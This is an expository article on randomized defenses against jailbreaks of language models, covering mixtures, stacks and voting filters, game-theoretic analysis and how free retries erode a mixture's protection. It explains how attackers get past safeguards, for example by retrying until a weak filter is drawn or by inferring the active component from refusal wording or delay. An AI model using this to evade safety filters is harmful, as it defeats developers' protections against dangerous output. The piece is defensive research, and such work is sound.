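# Randomized defenses against jailbreaks: their value against one attempt and against repeated attempts

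## What it means to randomize a defense

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer means it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker usually starts with a request the model would refuse and disguises it, for instance as a code-completion exercise, until the model answers. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful if a judge, usually another program, decides that the response fulfills the attacker's original intent. The judge does not consider the disguised prompt, because its wording may no longer resemble the original request.

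Developers have several defenses against jailbreaks, all imperfect. They can try to get more protection from them by choosing one at random, so that an attacker cannot prepare for the one in use. This idea is older than language models, and whether it works depends a good deal on how many times the attacker can try.

### The defenses

In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on curated examples until it declines harmful requests without outside help. Xu and colleagues note that most of the work comes up front, with little added when the model answers, but that the developer must repeat the training for every model.

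Input classifiers are separate programs that read a prompt before the model does and block it if it looks dangerous. Some are crude, such as likelihood filters, which catch strings of gibberish by rejecting text whose probability under a language model is too low. Others are language models of several billion parameters that developers have trained to recognize harmful requests. Output classifiers read the model's answer, often together with the prompt, and can withhold it. They have more information than input classifiers but must wait for the model to answer. In *SoK*, a survey that covers only external guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier in both positions and found that the output version caused more delay but blocked fewer harmless prompts. For one classifier, WildGuard, the output version blocked under 5 percent of a set of innocent but alarming-sounding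 questions, while the input version blocked more than 10 percent.

Prompt rewriting adds a safety instruction to the prompt, or alters the text to remove whatever makes the jailbreak work, and passes the result on without blocking anything. It tends to take little compute and give weak protection. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defenses on two older models and found that no single defense was best in every case. The best combination of rewriters cut attack success by about 30 percent on average, while the best single input classifier cut it by about 80 percent.

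The defenses that a developer chooses among at random are called components. Classifiers and rewriters are convenient components because a service can swap them between requests. Refusal training is less convenient because it changes the model itself, so randomizing over it would require running several differently trained models.

### Mixtures, stacks and votes

A mixture picks one of its component defenses at random with stated probabilities, such as defense A on 70 percent of requests and defense B on the other 30 percent. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. If a particular jailbreak succeeds with probability 0.2 against A and 0.1 against B, it succeeds against the mixture with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The result is always a weighted average, so against any one fixed attack a mixture does no better than its best component. Any advantage comes from the attacker having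 to choose an attack without knowing which defense will be picked.

In a randomized defense, the system must choose at random which defense to apply to a request. Some systems instead use a router that reads the request and sends it to the defense best suited to it. The machine-learning literature calls this kind of design a "mixture of experts", but the mixture isn't random, and an attacker who understands the router can predict where a prompt will go.

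Stacking means running every component on every request, so that an attack must pass them all. If the two defenses above fail independently, the jailbreak gets through a stack of both with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. They seldom do. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two components that judge the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

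Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of getting past each component alone, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With ρ = 0.5, the stack in the example lets through an attack with probability 0.08. At two thirds, the largest correlation possible with these numbers, the probability is 0.1, the same as for B alone. So a stack of filters blocks at least as much as any mixture of the same filters, whatever the correlation.

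That guarantee holds only when each component checks the same prompt without changing it. It also covers only a single prompt, and an attacker who studies the whole pipeline may find a better one. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of defenses around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, and no pair did better than its stronger member. One pair let through 72.3% of attacks, while its stronger member let through 72.0%.

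Voting is easier to mistake for a mixture because it uses randomness internally. In SmoothLLM, the best-known example, the defense makes several copies of a prompt, randomly scrambles some characters in each, has the model answer all of them, and lets the majority decide whether the request was safe. The vote is meant to reduce the randomness in the outcome. If a jailbreak survives the scrambling in 30 percent of copies, a defense that drew a single noisy copy would fail 30 percent of the time, while a majority vote over eleven independent copies would fail about 8 percent of the time. If the jailbreak survives in 70 percent of copies, the same vote would fail about 92 percent of the time. Voting therefore pushes the probability of failure toward zero or one, and it requires the model to generate several answers for every one the user sees.

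Wang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of one attack, which appends an optimized string of nonsense, from 0.13 to 0.02 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the average success rate over nine attacks rose from 0.237 with no defense to 0.303 with SmoothLLM. The whole rise came from one attack that spreads its request over several turns of conversation.

### Why mix, if a stack blocks more

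The case for a mixture rests on what a stack costs, in computing and in harmless requests refused.

Luo and Han's most secure combination has two input classifiers, a rewriter and three output classifiers. Together they have 43.1 billion parameters, about five times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model used in the timing tests, where they added 2.16 seconds to the average response. A mixture avoids most of that computation by running only one component per request. It reduces memory use less, because every component must stay loaded.

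In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a full stack of safeguards refused far more harmless prompts than a random mixture of the same safeguards would. They ran seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and sent 100 harmless prompts, each written as the innocent counterpart of a harmful one. The model refused 8 with no safeguard and 39 with the worst single safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own, because some components change the text that later ones inspect. The seven safeguards averaged about 20 refusals when used singly, so a mixture with equal probabilities would also refuse about 20. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the stack refused 398, while an equal mixture would refuse about a third by the same arithmetic.

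Those figures flatter mixing. Seven safeguards is a lot, the model is old, and the prompts sit right at the border of what a safeguard ought to block. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Luo and Han's large stack refused only about 8 percent of 250 harmless test questions. A stack of just two input classifiers refused 1.2 percent, added no measurable delay, and still cut attack success by 90 percent on the first model and 85 percent on the second. A developer who finds the full stack too expensive can therefore build a smaller one, and a mixture has to compete with that option as well. (The two combine, too: nothing prevents a component from being a small stack.)

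### Fresh draws, fixed draws and accidental ones

A developer who mixes defenses must also decide how often to draw a component at random. With a fresh draw, the service chooses a component for each request. With a fixed draw, it chooses once for an account, a session or a period and keeps that choice. Over a large population of users, the two produce the same average exposure to each component. But an individual attacker can probe the same defense repeatedly under a fixed draw, while a fresh draw may present a different one on each request.

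Fixed draws need a service that can run different defenses for different accounts, and some providers appear to have one. Luo and Han kept the strongest commercial models out of their main tests partly because providers may adjust safety mechanisms per account, for example by putting stricter filters on accounts with repeated violations. Those adjustments depend on an account's behavior, but the same system could assign defenses at random.

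How well a defense works depends on what the attacker knows as well as on what the service does. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a rewriting defense, distinguishes an attacker who is unaware of any defense, one who knows that a defense is active but not which rule it applies, and one who knows the rule and can optimize against it. The paper claims no robustness against the third attacker, and its experiments replay existing attacks, so they test only the first. A mixture is meant to keep a well-informed attacker in a position like the second, knowing every component and every probability but not which component will handle the next request.

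Language models also behave randomly when no one has added randomness as a defense. A model normally samples its answer word by word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Wang and colleagues use a formal definition of a jailbreak that allows for this, in which the attacker looks for the prompt with the highest probability of producing a harmful answer. *The Instability of Safety (2025)* reports that when only the random seed changed, models at temperature 1 switched between refusing and complying on 12 to 24 percent of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely word, they still switched on 5 to 12 percent, though part of that is noise in the program that judged the answers.

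Alotaibi and Ahmed saw the same thing at temperature 0. About 6 percent of responses changed when they ran identical prompts a second time, apparently because the arithmetic depends on which other requests the computer processes in the same batch. In 4.7 percent of pairs of identical calls, the language model they used to grade responses also gave opposite verdicts on whether a jailbreak had succeeded. That model was a research tool, not part of a defense, but a classifier built on a language model could easily be inconsistent in the same way.

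How much an attacker can gain from sampling randomness varies greatly by model. Luo and Han sent 100 plainly harmful requests, with no disguise, at temperature 1. Vicuna complied with 58 of them at least once in 5 tries and with 98 at least once in 80. For GPT-4o the figures were 7 and 11. This accidental randomness differs from a mixture in a way that matters to a developer, because nobody set its odds. Any mixture adds its own randomness to what sampling already produces.

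### The game

The standard way to analyze a deliberate random choice is as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The defender picks a component or a mixture of components, and the attacker picks an attack. The attacker's payoff is s, the probability that a single attempt gets harmful help, and the defender wants s as low as possible. Zero-sum is a simplification, since a real developer also cares about computing costs and annoyed customers, and the attacker doesn't gain from either.

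In the one-shot game, the attacker gets a single attempt, and randomizing the defense can help. In the repeated game, the attacker gets many attempts but needs only one success, because there is no need to extract the same instructions twice. An attacker who can retry freely can keep trying until the defense randomly selects a component that fails. The relevant measure in the repeated game is therefore the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds. Papers call this ASR@N, for "attack success rate", and usually report it as the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts worked.

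Much of the disagreement over randomized defenses comes from whether a writer has in mind an attacker with one attempt or one with repeated attempts. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, proposed adding randomness to spam filters and intrusion detectors, both in training and in use, because spammers work out which features a filter relies on and remove them. Yang's experiments showed a gain in robustness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reached nearly the opposite recommendation, arguing that randomness can directly make a defense more vulnerable to an attacker who repeats the attack and that developers should avoid it where they can. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advised testers to first hold the random choice fixed and check that the attack works,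 then restore the randomness gradually and see whether success falls. If an attack fails even with the choice held fixed, the attack itself is probably broken, and its failure is not evidence that the randomness helps.

In an invented example of this game, the defender has two defenses, A and B, and the attacker has two attacks, X and Y. Each cell gives the probability that one attempt succeeds.

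| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Attack Y | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Each defense almost always stops one attack but fails half the time against the other. If a developer always uses A, attackers can respond with X, and if the developer always uses B, they can respond with Y.

Real defenses rarely complement each other as neatly as the two in the invented table. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, the likelihood filter stopped every prompt that carried a fixed nonsense string but let fluent, optimized prompts succeed 72 percent of the time, which looks like one column of the table. But no other safeguard had the reverse weakness. The fluent prompts did at least as well as the nonsense string against all seven safeguards. One safeguard, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, did far better than the rest on the fluent prompts, letting through only 3 percent, and mixing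 it with any of the others would have made the defense worse. Even that ranking depends on the attacker. When a second language model rewrote the prompts, the same classifier let through 19 percent. The invented table is thus a favorable case for randomizing, because each defense is strong where the other is weak.

The value of randomizing a defense is how much a mixture improves on always using the best single component. The improvement can be a lower chance that an attack succeeds, or an increase in what the attacker must spend, in attempts, money or closed accounts, to get one success. A defense can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second, because an attacker who spends almost nothing per attempt can make up for worse odds by trying more often.

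## Theory: a single attempt

In the invented game, a developer who always runs the same defense, whether A or B, gives an attacker with one attempt a success probability of 0.5. A mixture of the two can nearly halve that probability.

### Solving the game

Suppose the developer runs A with probability p and B the rest of the time. X then succeeds with probability 0.01 + 0.49p, and Y with probability 0.5 − 0.49p. The attacker knows p and picks the attack that is more likely to succeed, so the developer does best by making the two probabilities equal. At p = 1/2, both attacks succeed with probability 0.255. Any other p gives one of the attacks a higher chance, such as 0.353 for X at p = 0.7.

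No other rule for choosing between A and B could keep the attacker's chance of success below 0.255. An attacker who sends X or Y with equal probability succeeds with probability 0.255 against A and against B, and therefore against every mixture of them.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, extends this match to every zero-sum game with finitely many options. If both sides may randomize, the lowest success rate to which the defender can hold the attacker equals the highest rate the attacker can guarantee. If neither side may randomize, the two rates can differ widely. Here the developer can hold the attacker only to 0.5 with a single defense, and an attacker who had to announce a single attack in advance could guarantee only 0.01. The gap is the value of seeing the other side's choice before making one's own. Randomizing takes that advantage away from the attacker,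 because the defense has not yet been drawn when the attacker chooses an attack.

The whole gain of 0.245 comes from the attacker not knowing which defense is in use, since mixing makes neither defense stronger. An attacker who knows the defense always sends the right attack for it. Against the mixture, the attacker has to choose an attack without knowing, and half the time it is the wrong one for the defense in use. By comparison, stacking A and B would let either attack through at most 1 percent of the time.

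### When the gain disappears

Randomization helps only if the attacker must act before learning which component was drawn. If the wording of a refusal or the delay before an answer revealed the component, the attacker's success probability would return to 0.5. Partial clues raise it in proportion to how much they improve the attacker's guess. An attacker who guesses the component correctly six times in ten succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.304.

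The components must also be vulnerable to different attacks. Suppose we add an attack Z that succeeds with probability 0.3 against both A and B. An attacker who knew which defense was in use would do better with X or Y, but Z is the best attack against the mixture and raises the attacker's success from 0.255 to 0.3. If Z succeeds half the time against both, the mixture is no better than A or B alone. The fluent prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests are a mild real example of such an all-purpose attack.

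Adding components doesn't necessarily help either. Let C be a defense that X beats with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.2. C is worse than A against both attacks, so the developer would do better to give C's probability to A. Even the best single defense can be useless to the mixture. If X and Y instead each beat C with probability 0.3, C is the best single defense of the three, but the even mixture of A and B does better against both attacks, and any weight on C makes things worse. If X and Y each beat C with probability 0.2, the developer should run C all the time.

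| Change to the game | Attacker's success against the best single defense | Attacker's success against the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.255 |
| New attack, 0.3 against both defenses | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| New attack, 0.5 against both defenses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New defense, 0.6 against X and 0.2 against Y | 0.5 | 0.255 |
| New defense, 0.3 against both attacks | 0.3 | 0.255 |
| New defense, 0.2 against both attacks | 0.2 | 0.2 |

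### The same game with classifiers

Most of the theory is about classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as an image. The attacker may change each input by up to a small fixed distance to get a wrong label. A classifier's adversarial risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong when the attacker makes the best permitted change to each one. There are infinitely many possible classifiers and changes, so von Neumann's theorem for finite games doesn't apply.

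In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied the game between an attacker and a defender whose classifier has two labels. They proved that if neither side randomizes and the attacker faces a penalty for altering inputs, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. Because of the penalty, the attacker alters only the inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. The strip just inside the boundary then loses the inputs that belong there, so the defender's best reply is to relabel the strip. That moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one.

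The proof depends on the attacker's penalty. Without it, the attacker has no reason to leave alone the inputs it cannot get misclassified, and may push every input toward the decision boundary. In one example with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions, the defender then has no useful response, and the game reaches an equilibrium that Pinot and colleagues call trivial.

They then showed how to improve on any fixed classifier h₁. Let h₂ be the best classifier against the best attack on h₁. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. If λ is the attacker's penalty for altering one input, measured in misclassifications, the mixture has a strictly lower risk, after subtracting the attacker's penalties, whenever α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, this means α is above 0.9, so h₂ handles fewer than one input in ten. An attack that fools only h₂ therefore succeeds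 less than 10 percent of the time and incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the attacker has no reason to exploit weaknesses that only h₂ has.

In their small illustrated example, an attacker can get 8 points past the ordinary classifier. Retraining on the attacked points protects 5 of them but exposes 4 new ones, leaving 7 vulnerable. An even mixture gives 6 of the original attacks a 50% chance of success and adds 3 new attacks with the same chance, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

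The result is also restricted to attackers who do not randomize. Later researchers properly attacked the image classifiers that Pinot and colleagues built on this recipe and found them much weaker than they had first appeared.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets both sides randomize. Its opening example has three points on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to the negative class, while a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these belong to the positive class. The attacker can move any input by at most 1. Classifier f₁ labels inputs positive to the left of −1/2, and f₂ labels them positive to the right of +1/2. Each alone has an adversarial risk of 1, meaning that the attacker can make it misclassify every input. Against f₁, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to −1 and the inputs at −1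 to 0, and f₁ already misclassifies those at +1.

An even mixture of f₁ and f₂ has a risk of 3/4. The attacker must move the inputs at 0 either left or right, and each direction fools only one of the two classifiers. If the attacker always moved them right, the defender could switch to f₁ and cut the risk to 1/2. So the attacker has to randomize as well, and when both sides choose between their two options with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy.

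Meunier and colleagues proved a minimax theorem for classifiers, which shows that this kind of balance is general. The best risk the defender can guarantee equals the best the attacker can guarantee, for any number of labels and under mild conditions on how errors are counted. The attacker always has an optimal randomized attack, and the defender can come as close as desired to an optimal mixture. The defender cannot do better than mixing, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that mixing beats the best fixed classifier.

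### How much a mixture can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when the gain is positive for a given set of classifiers. Take two, with adversarial risks η₁ and η₂. Let R be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single alteration that fools both. Mixing helps exactly when

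R > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case, choosing each classifier with probability ½ is best and gives a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − R). Otherwise, it is best to always use the better classifier.

For jailbreaks, the components of R must meet a stricter condition than in the invented table. A defense's weak set is the set of harmful requests on which an attacker can beat it. Suppose the weak sets of A and B each cover half of all harmful requests, only X beats A and only Y beats B, and the attacker knows in advance which requests are in each set.

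- If the two weak sets are the same half, R is 0.5 and the mixture cuts the attacker's average success from 0.5 to 0.25.
- If they overlap only as much as chance would have it, R is 0.25 and the success rate falls to 0.375.
- If they don't overlap, R is zero and the rate stays at 0.5, because the attacker faces no dilemma on any request. The attacker sends X for requests in A's weak set and Y for those in B's.

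Mixing helps when the components fail on the same requests but are broken by different prompts. If the components in this example failed on different requests instead, stacking them would block every attack, but mixing them would provide no benefit.

The fair-coin rule also depends on what the attacker knows. In the invented table, the best odds shift gradually toward the better defense. If Y's success against B drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the best mixture uses B about 63 percent of the time, and the attacker succeeds with probability 0.192. In this example, the attacker cannot tell whether an attempt will work. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's setting, the attacker knows exactly which alterations fool which classifier, and on every contested input aims at the classifier more likely to be used. Any departure from equal odds therefore helps the attacker on all those inputs. A real jailbreaker is somewhere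 between the two, with some idea of which requests are easy but no certainty about any one attempt.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, had already found the same all-or-nothing pattern in a different problem, where the attacker tries to reconstruct the defender's filter from its past decisions. Their defender randomizes evenly between two filters against narrowly targeted attacks and tends to use the better filter alone against indiscriminate ones. Randomizing helps more when the filters disagree on more inputs. In their tests on spam filters, the advantage faded as they trained both filters on more data, because well-trained filters tend to agree.

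For mixtures of more than two components, Dbouk and Shanbhag give upper and lower bounds on adversarial risk. If the components' risks, from lowest to highest, are η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on, the mixture's risk is at most that of the worst component and at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. For risks of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the smallest of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.2, so no mixture can get below 0.2, and the third component does not lower that limit. In a pair, a component with more than twice the risk of its partner never helps. The h₂ in Pinot and colleagues' recipe has an adversarial risk of 1, so it cannot help a partner whose risk is below 0.5.

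The upper bound guarantees that a random mixture is at least as robust as its least robust member. A common alternative, a deterministic ensemble that averages its members' scores, can be less robust than all of them. The lower bound is harder to approach because alterations that fool one classifier tend to fool others, which keeps R small in practice.

### Replacing the random classifier by a fixed one

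Dbouk and Shanbhag compare a mixture with its own components. A developer could also combine those components into a new deterministic classifier, which removes the theoretical case for randomness when there are only two labels.

In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who knows everything except the random draw, and they measure the expected error on one attempt. They don't consider an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts. They start by generalizing the arithmetic of the invented game. For each input, they add up the probabilities of all components that the attacker could fool one at a time, then subtract the largest total probability of components that a single alteration can fool together. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a children's game in which one player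 wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The risk of a mixture equals the average risk of its components minus the average gap.

The gap can be very large. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an infinite family of classifiers, each of which the attacker can always fool, though no alteration fools two of them. Each classifier has a risk of 1, but choosing among them uniformly at random has a risk of 0. The gap is zero when the classifiers' boundaries nest inside one another, like those of a single filter run at several levels of strictness. An alteration that gets a harmful input past a strict setting also gets it past every laxer one, so mixing the settings never beats using the best one.

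The main construction turns any randomized two-label classifier into a nested family of fixed classifiers. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "harmful" to input x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that answers "harmful" whenever h(x) is greater than t.

If we draw t uniformly from [0, 1], it falls below h(x) with probability h(x), so this procedure answers "harmful" exactly as often as the original randomized classifier. The original is thus equivalent to a mixture of fixed classifiers with nested boundaries. The alteration that lowers h the most on a harmful input is the attacker's best choice against every threshold. The gap is therefore zero and the risk is the average over thresholds, so some threshold must do at least as well as the average.

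In Meunier and colleagues' example, the even mixture of f₁ and f₂ answers "positive" with probability 1/2 outside the interval from −1/2 to +1/2 and never inside it. Under the construction, any threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that answers "positive" everywhere outside the interval, and its adversarial risk is 1. Any threshold of 1/2 or more gives a classifier that always answers "negative". It misclassifies the positive half of the inputs, and the attacker cannot change its answer on the rest, so its risk is 1/2. The mixture's risk is the average of the two, 3/4, so the classifier that always answers "negative" does better than the mixture.

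The two results don't conflict, because the mixture beats f₁ and f₂, while the better fixed classifier, h, comes from a larger family that includes weighted votes of the original components. Computing h(x) also requires running every component on every input, so h loses the reduction in computation that made the mixture attractive. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomizing cannot lower the risk for a family that contains all such combinations. Pinot and colleagues' theorem about beating any fixed classifier is compatible with this result only because their attacker is penalized for attacking.

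Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, remove the randomness in another way, again for two labels. They draw a set of random choices in advance and let the resulting fixed classifiers vote. With enough voters, the vote is right wherever the random classifier is right well over half the time. They applied the procedure to an image defense that inserts random filters into the network, and the fixed version resisted several attacks better than the random one.

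### More than two labels

With more than two labels the construction fails, because an answer's probabilities no longer lie on a single scale that the attacker pushes up or down. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows how much better a random classifier can then do than any fixed one.

Their simplest example has five points in a ring, equally common and each with its own label. Each point shares one spot with each of its two neighbors, and the attacker can move the point to either spot. A fixed classifier must give each shared spot one label, so at most one of any two neighbors is safe. It can therefore protect at most two of the five points, for a risk of 3/5. A randomized classifier can give each shared spot either neighbor's label with probability 1/2. Every point is then classified correctly half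 the time, so the risk is 1/2.

Randomizing helps only if the ring has an odd number of points. In a ring with two labels, conflicting neighbors must have different labels, so the labels alternate and the number of points is even. A fixed classifier can then protect every second point, which is half of them, and randomizing does no better.

The gain from randomizing grows with the number of labels. Suppose K equally common points have different labels, and an attacker can move any two of them, but no three, to the same spot. A fixed classifier can protect only one point, while a randomized one can get each point right at least half the time. With ten labels, randomizing lowers the risk from 0.9 to at most 0.5, and the gain approaches 1/2 as K increases.

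These constructions show that large gains are possible, but not that they are common. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a quick test that can rule out a gain for a given set of points, but deciding whether the gain exceeds a stated size is computationally intractable in general. Their analysis covers only finite sets of points.

### Refusing or answering

Deciding whether to refuse or answer a request resembles the two-label case, with harmful requests to be refused and harmless ones answered. Some filters sort harmful requests by subject, such as weapons or malware, but if all these categories lead to a refusal, an attacker gains nothing when the filter mistakes one for another. In jailbreaking, only harmful requests are disguised, but the threshold argument still works because it treats each request separately.

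So for filters that each return a verdict on the same request, some fixed way of combining the verdicts does at least as well as the random choice. With two filters and even odds, there are only two candidates. One is the stack, which refuses if either filter objects. The other is a unanimous rule, which refuses only if both object. (Rewriters fit less well, because they return altered text and no verdict to combine.)

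In the invented game, if A and B fail independently, the stack lets either attack through with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the unanimous rule lets it through with probability 0.505. The mixture lets it through with probability 0.255, the average of the two. Suppose also that each filter wrongly refuses 4 percent of harmless requests, and that the two never wrongly refuse the same request. The stack then refuses 8 percent of harmless requests, the unanimous rule none, and the mixture 4 percent. Because the mixture is halfway between the two fixed rules on both kinds of error, one of those rules is always at least as good as the mixture, however many wrongful refusals a developer would accept to prevent one successful jailbreak.

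That reasoning assumes the developer adds the two kinds of error together with fixed weights. Many developers probably cap refusals of harmless requests instead. If the cap is 5 percent, the stack exceeds it, and the unanimous rule stops fewer jailbreaks than either filter would alone. The mixture is then the best of the rules considered here, at 0.255. The developer could also make both filters more lenient until their stack refused only 5 percent. Whether that would beat the mixture depends on how quickly the filters weaken as they become more lenient, which the theory does not determine in general.

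## Theory: free retries

An attacker who can retry freely fails only if every attempt fails. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and a fresh draw makes the attempts independent of one another. All N of them then fail with probability (1 − s)^N, so the attacker's success within N attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^N

For a mixture, s is the weighted average of its components' success probabilities.

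### From the average to the weakest component

Suppose an attacker keeps sending attack X to the running example's even mixture of A and B, so that s is 0.255.

| Attempts with X | A alone | B alone | Average of A and B | Mixture, fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.385 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.049 | 0.509 | 0.771 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.096 | 0.547 | 0.947 |
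| 20 | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.591 | 0.997 |

With one attempt, X's chance of success against the mixture is exactly halfway between its chances against A and B. With ten attempts, X does almost as well against the mixture as against A, the component it beats more easily, because A handles about five of the ten and five attempts against A are nearly always enough. B blocks almost all of the rest, but that doesn't undo a success against A.

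The column for B alone makes B look safer than it is, because an attacker who knows that the developer always uses B will send Y. Against a well-informed attacker, either defense alone gives way within ten attempts with probability 0.999. The mixture is still better than that, but its advantage shrinks from 0.245 for one attempt to 0.052 for ten and 0.003 for twenty. (It is largest at two attempts, where it reaches 0.305.)

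### What counts as another attempt

The formula assumes that each attempt is a new chance. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report accidentally breaking this assumption. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt for a given request, and they had set the target model's temperature to 0 with a fixed random seed, so the hundred answers they recorded per request were copies of a single attempt. They raised the temperature to 1 and ran everything again.

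Attempts can differ because the attacker changes the prompt, the model samples a different answer, or the defense makes a random choice. A mixture with fresh draws makes a new random choice on every attempt, even if the attacker resends the same prompt and the model is deterministic.

The randomness of the model's own sampling can be enough for a retry to succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), 50 percent of requests eventually produced an answer that a language-model judge counted as a successful jailbreak when they were resent unchanged. An informal manual review put the figure at 42 percent, and a cruder check that only looked for refusal phrases put it at 100 percent. The paper leaves open how much of the increase over a single attempt is real, since more sampling also produces more incoherent answers that might fool a judge.

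The formula also needs a value of s for each request. If requests differ, the formula should be applied to each one and the results averaged, which can give a very different result from applying it once to the average s. Zhang and colleagues tested two defenses on the model Gemma-2-9B with 100 harmful requests and 100 attempts at each. SAGE, which instructs the model to judge a request before answering it, stopped 99.8 percent of individual attempts. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6 percent. If every request were equally easy to jailbreak, the formula would predict at least one successful attempt on about 18 requests with SAGE and 99 with the classifier, but the actual numbers were 12 and 10.

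The classifier's failures were all on ten of the hundred requests, where about 44 percent of attempts succeeded. Even on the requests where SAGE failed at least once, it failed on fewer than 2 percent of attempts, but a hundred attempts were enough to find those failures. We therefore can't predict much about retries from the success rate per attempt unless we also know how the failures are spread over requests.

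### Weak sets under retries

The extreme case of concentrated failure is a defense that either always or never fails on a given request, as a deterministic filter does when the prompt is unchanged. Suppose A fails on 30 percent of harmful requests and B on 20 percent, including 10 percent on which both fail.

An even mixture lets through 25 percent of requests on the first attempt, made up of the 10 percent that both defenses miss and half of the 30 percent that only one misses. An attacker who resends a refused request gets another random draw, so any request that at least one defense misses will eventually get through. Those requests make up 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 percent, the union of the two weak sets. The mixture lets through 32.5 percent within two attempts, already worse than A alone, and 39 percent within five.

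So with free retries, the mixture is worse than either of its components alone. On any single request, it is only as strong as its weaker component. A is weaker on some requests and B on others, so the attacker can succeed on any request where either one fails.

Changing the odds of using A only changes how fast the success rate approaches 40 percent. If the developer uses A on one attempt in ten, the first attempt succeeds for 21 percent of requests, and at least one of the first 20 attempts succeeds for 37.6 percent.

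This is one reason two evaluations of the same mixture can disagree. Luo and Han list both ASR@N and a measure that averages over all N attempts. In this example, the expected average stays at 25 percent for any number of attempts, while ASR@N climbs toward 40 percent.

Retries also change which components are worth mixing. In the earlier example, the weak sets of A and B each covered half of all harmful requests. Only X beat A, and only Y beat B.

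| Weak sets of A and B | Either defense alone | Mixture, one attempt | Mixture, free retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same half of requests | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Overlap only by chance | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| No overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A persistent attacker eventually gets every request through if the defenses' weak sets don't overlap. If the weak sets coincide, retries remove the benefit of mixing, but the attacker does no better than against one defense. When each defense either always or never fails on a given request, this is the only case in which mixing is no worse than the best defense alone after enough retries.

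Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard around Vicuna-7B separately. The attacker beat a detector of odd-looking text on 74 percent of harmful requests, a voting defense like SmoothLLM on 65 percent, and both on 59 percent. These results suggest that the attacker can beat at least one of the two on roughly 80 percent of requests (74 + 65 − 59), which is higher than the rate for either alone.

But the attack involves luck, so a second try helps even when there is no defense. Two independent runs against the bare model each succeeded on about 74 percent of requests. The correlation between them was 0.62, which implies that at least one run succeeded on about 81 percent. The extra losses in this pair may therefore have nothing to do with differences between the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed also find overlap. The choice of request accounted for 69 percent of the variance in whether an attempt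 worked, so on this weakly protected model, mostly the same requests were hard or easy whichever safeguard was used. This overlap is reassuring for a developer who mixes safeguards, but it also suggests that none of them adds much protection.

Retries are a clearer problem for a mixture of a strong and a weak defense. If a developer used the best classifier but randomly sent even one attempt in a hundred to the likelihood filter from the same tests, an attacker with enough retries would succeed on at least 72 percent of requests, the filter's rate, instead of the classifier's 3 percent. Over 300 attempts, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of reaching the filter at least once.

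### The delay that remains

When attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/s attempts on average to succeed once. In the running example, that is 2 attempts for an attacker who knows which single defense is in use and 3.92 for one who faces the mixture. With unlimited retries, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability 1 in both cases, but the mixture nearly doubles the average number of attempts.

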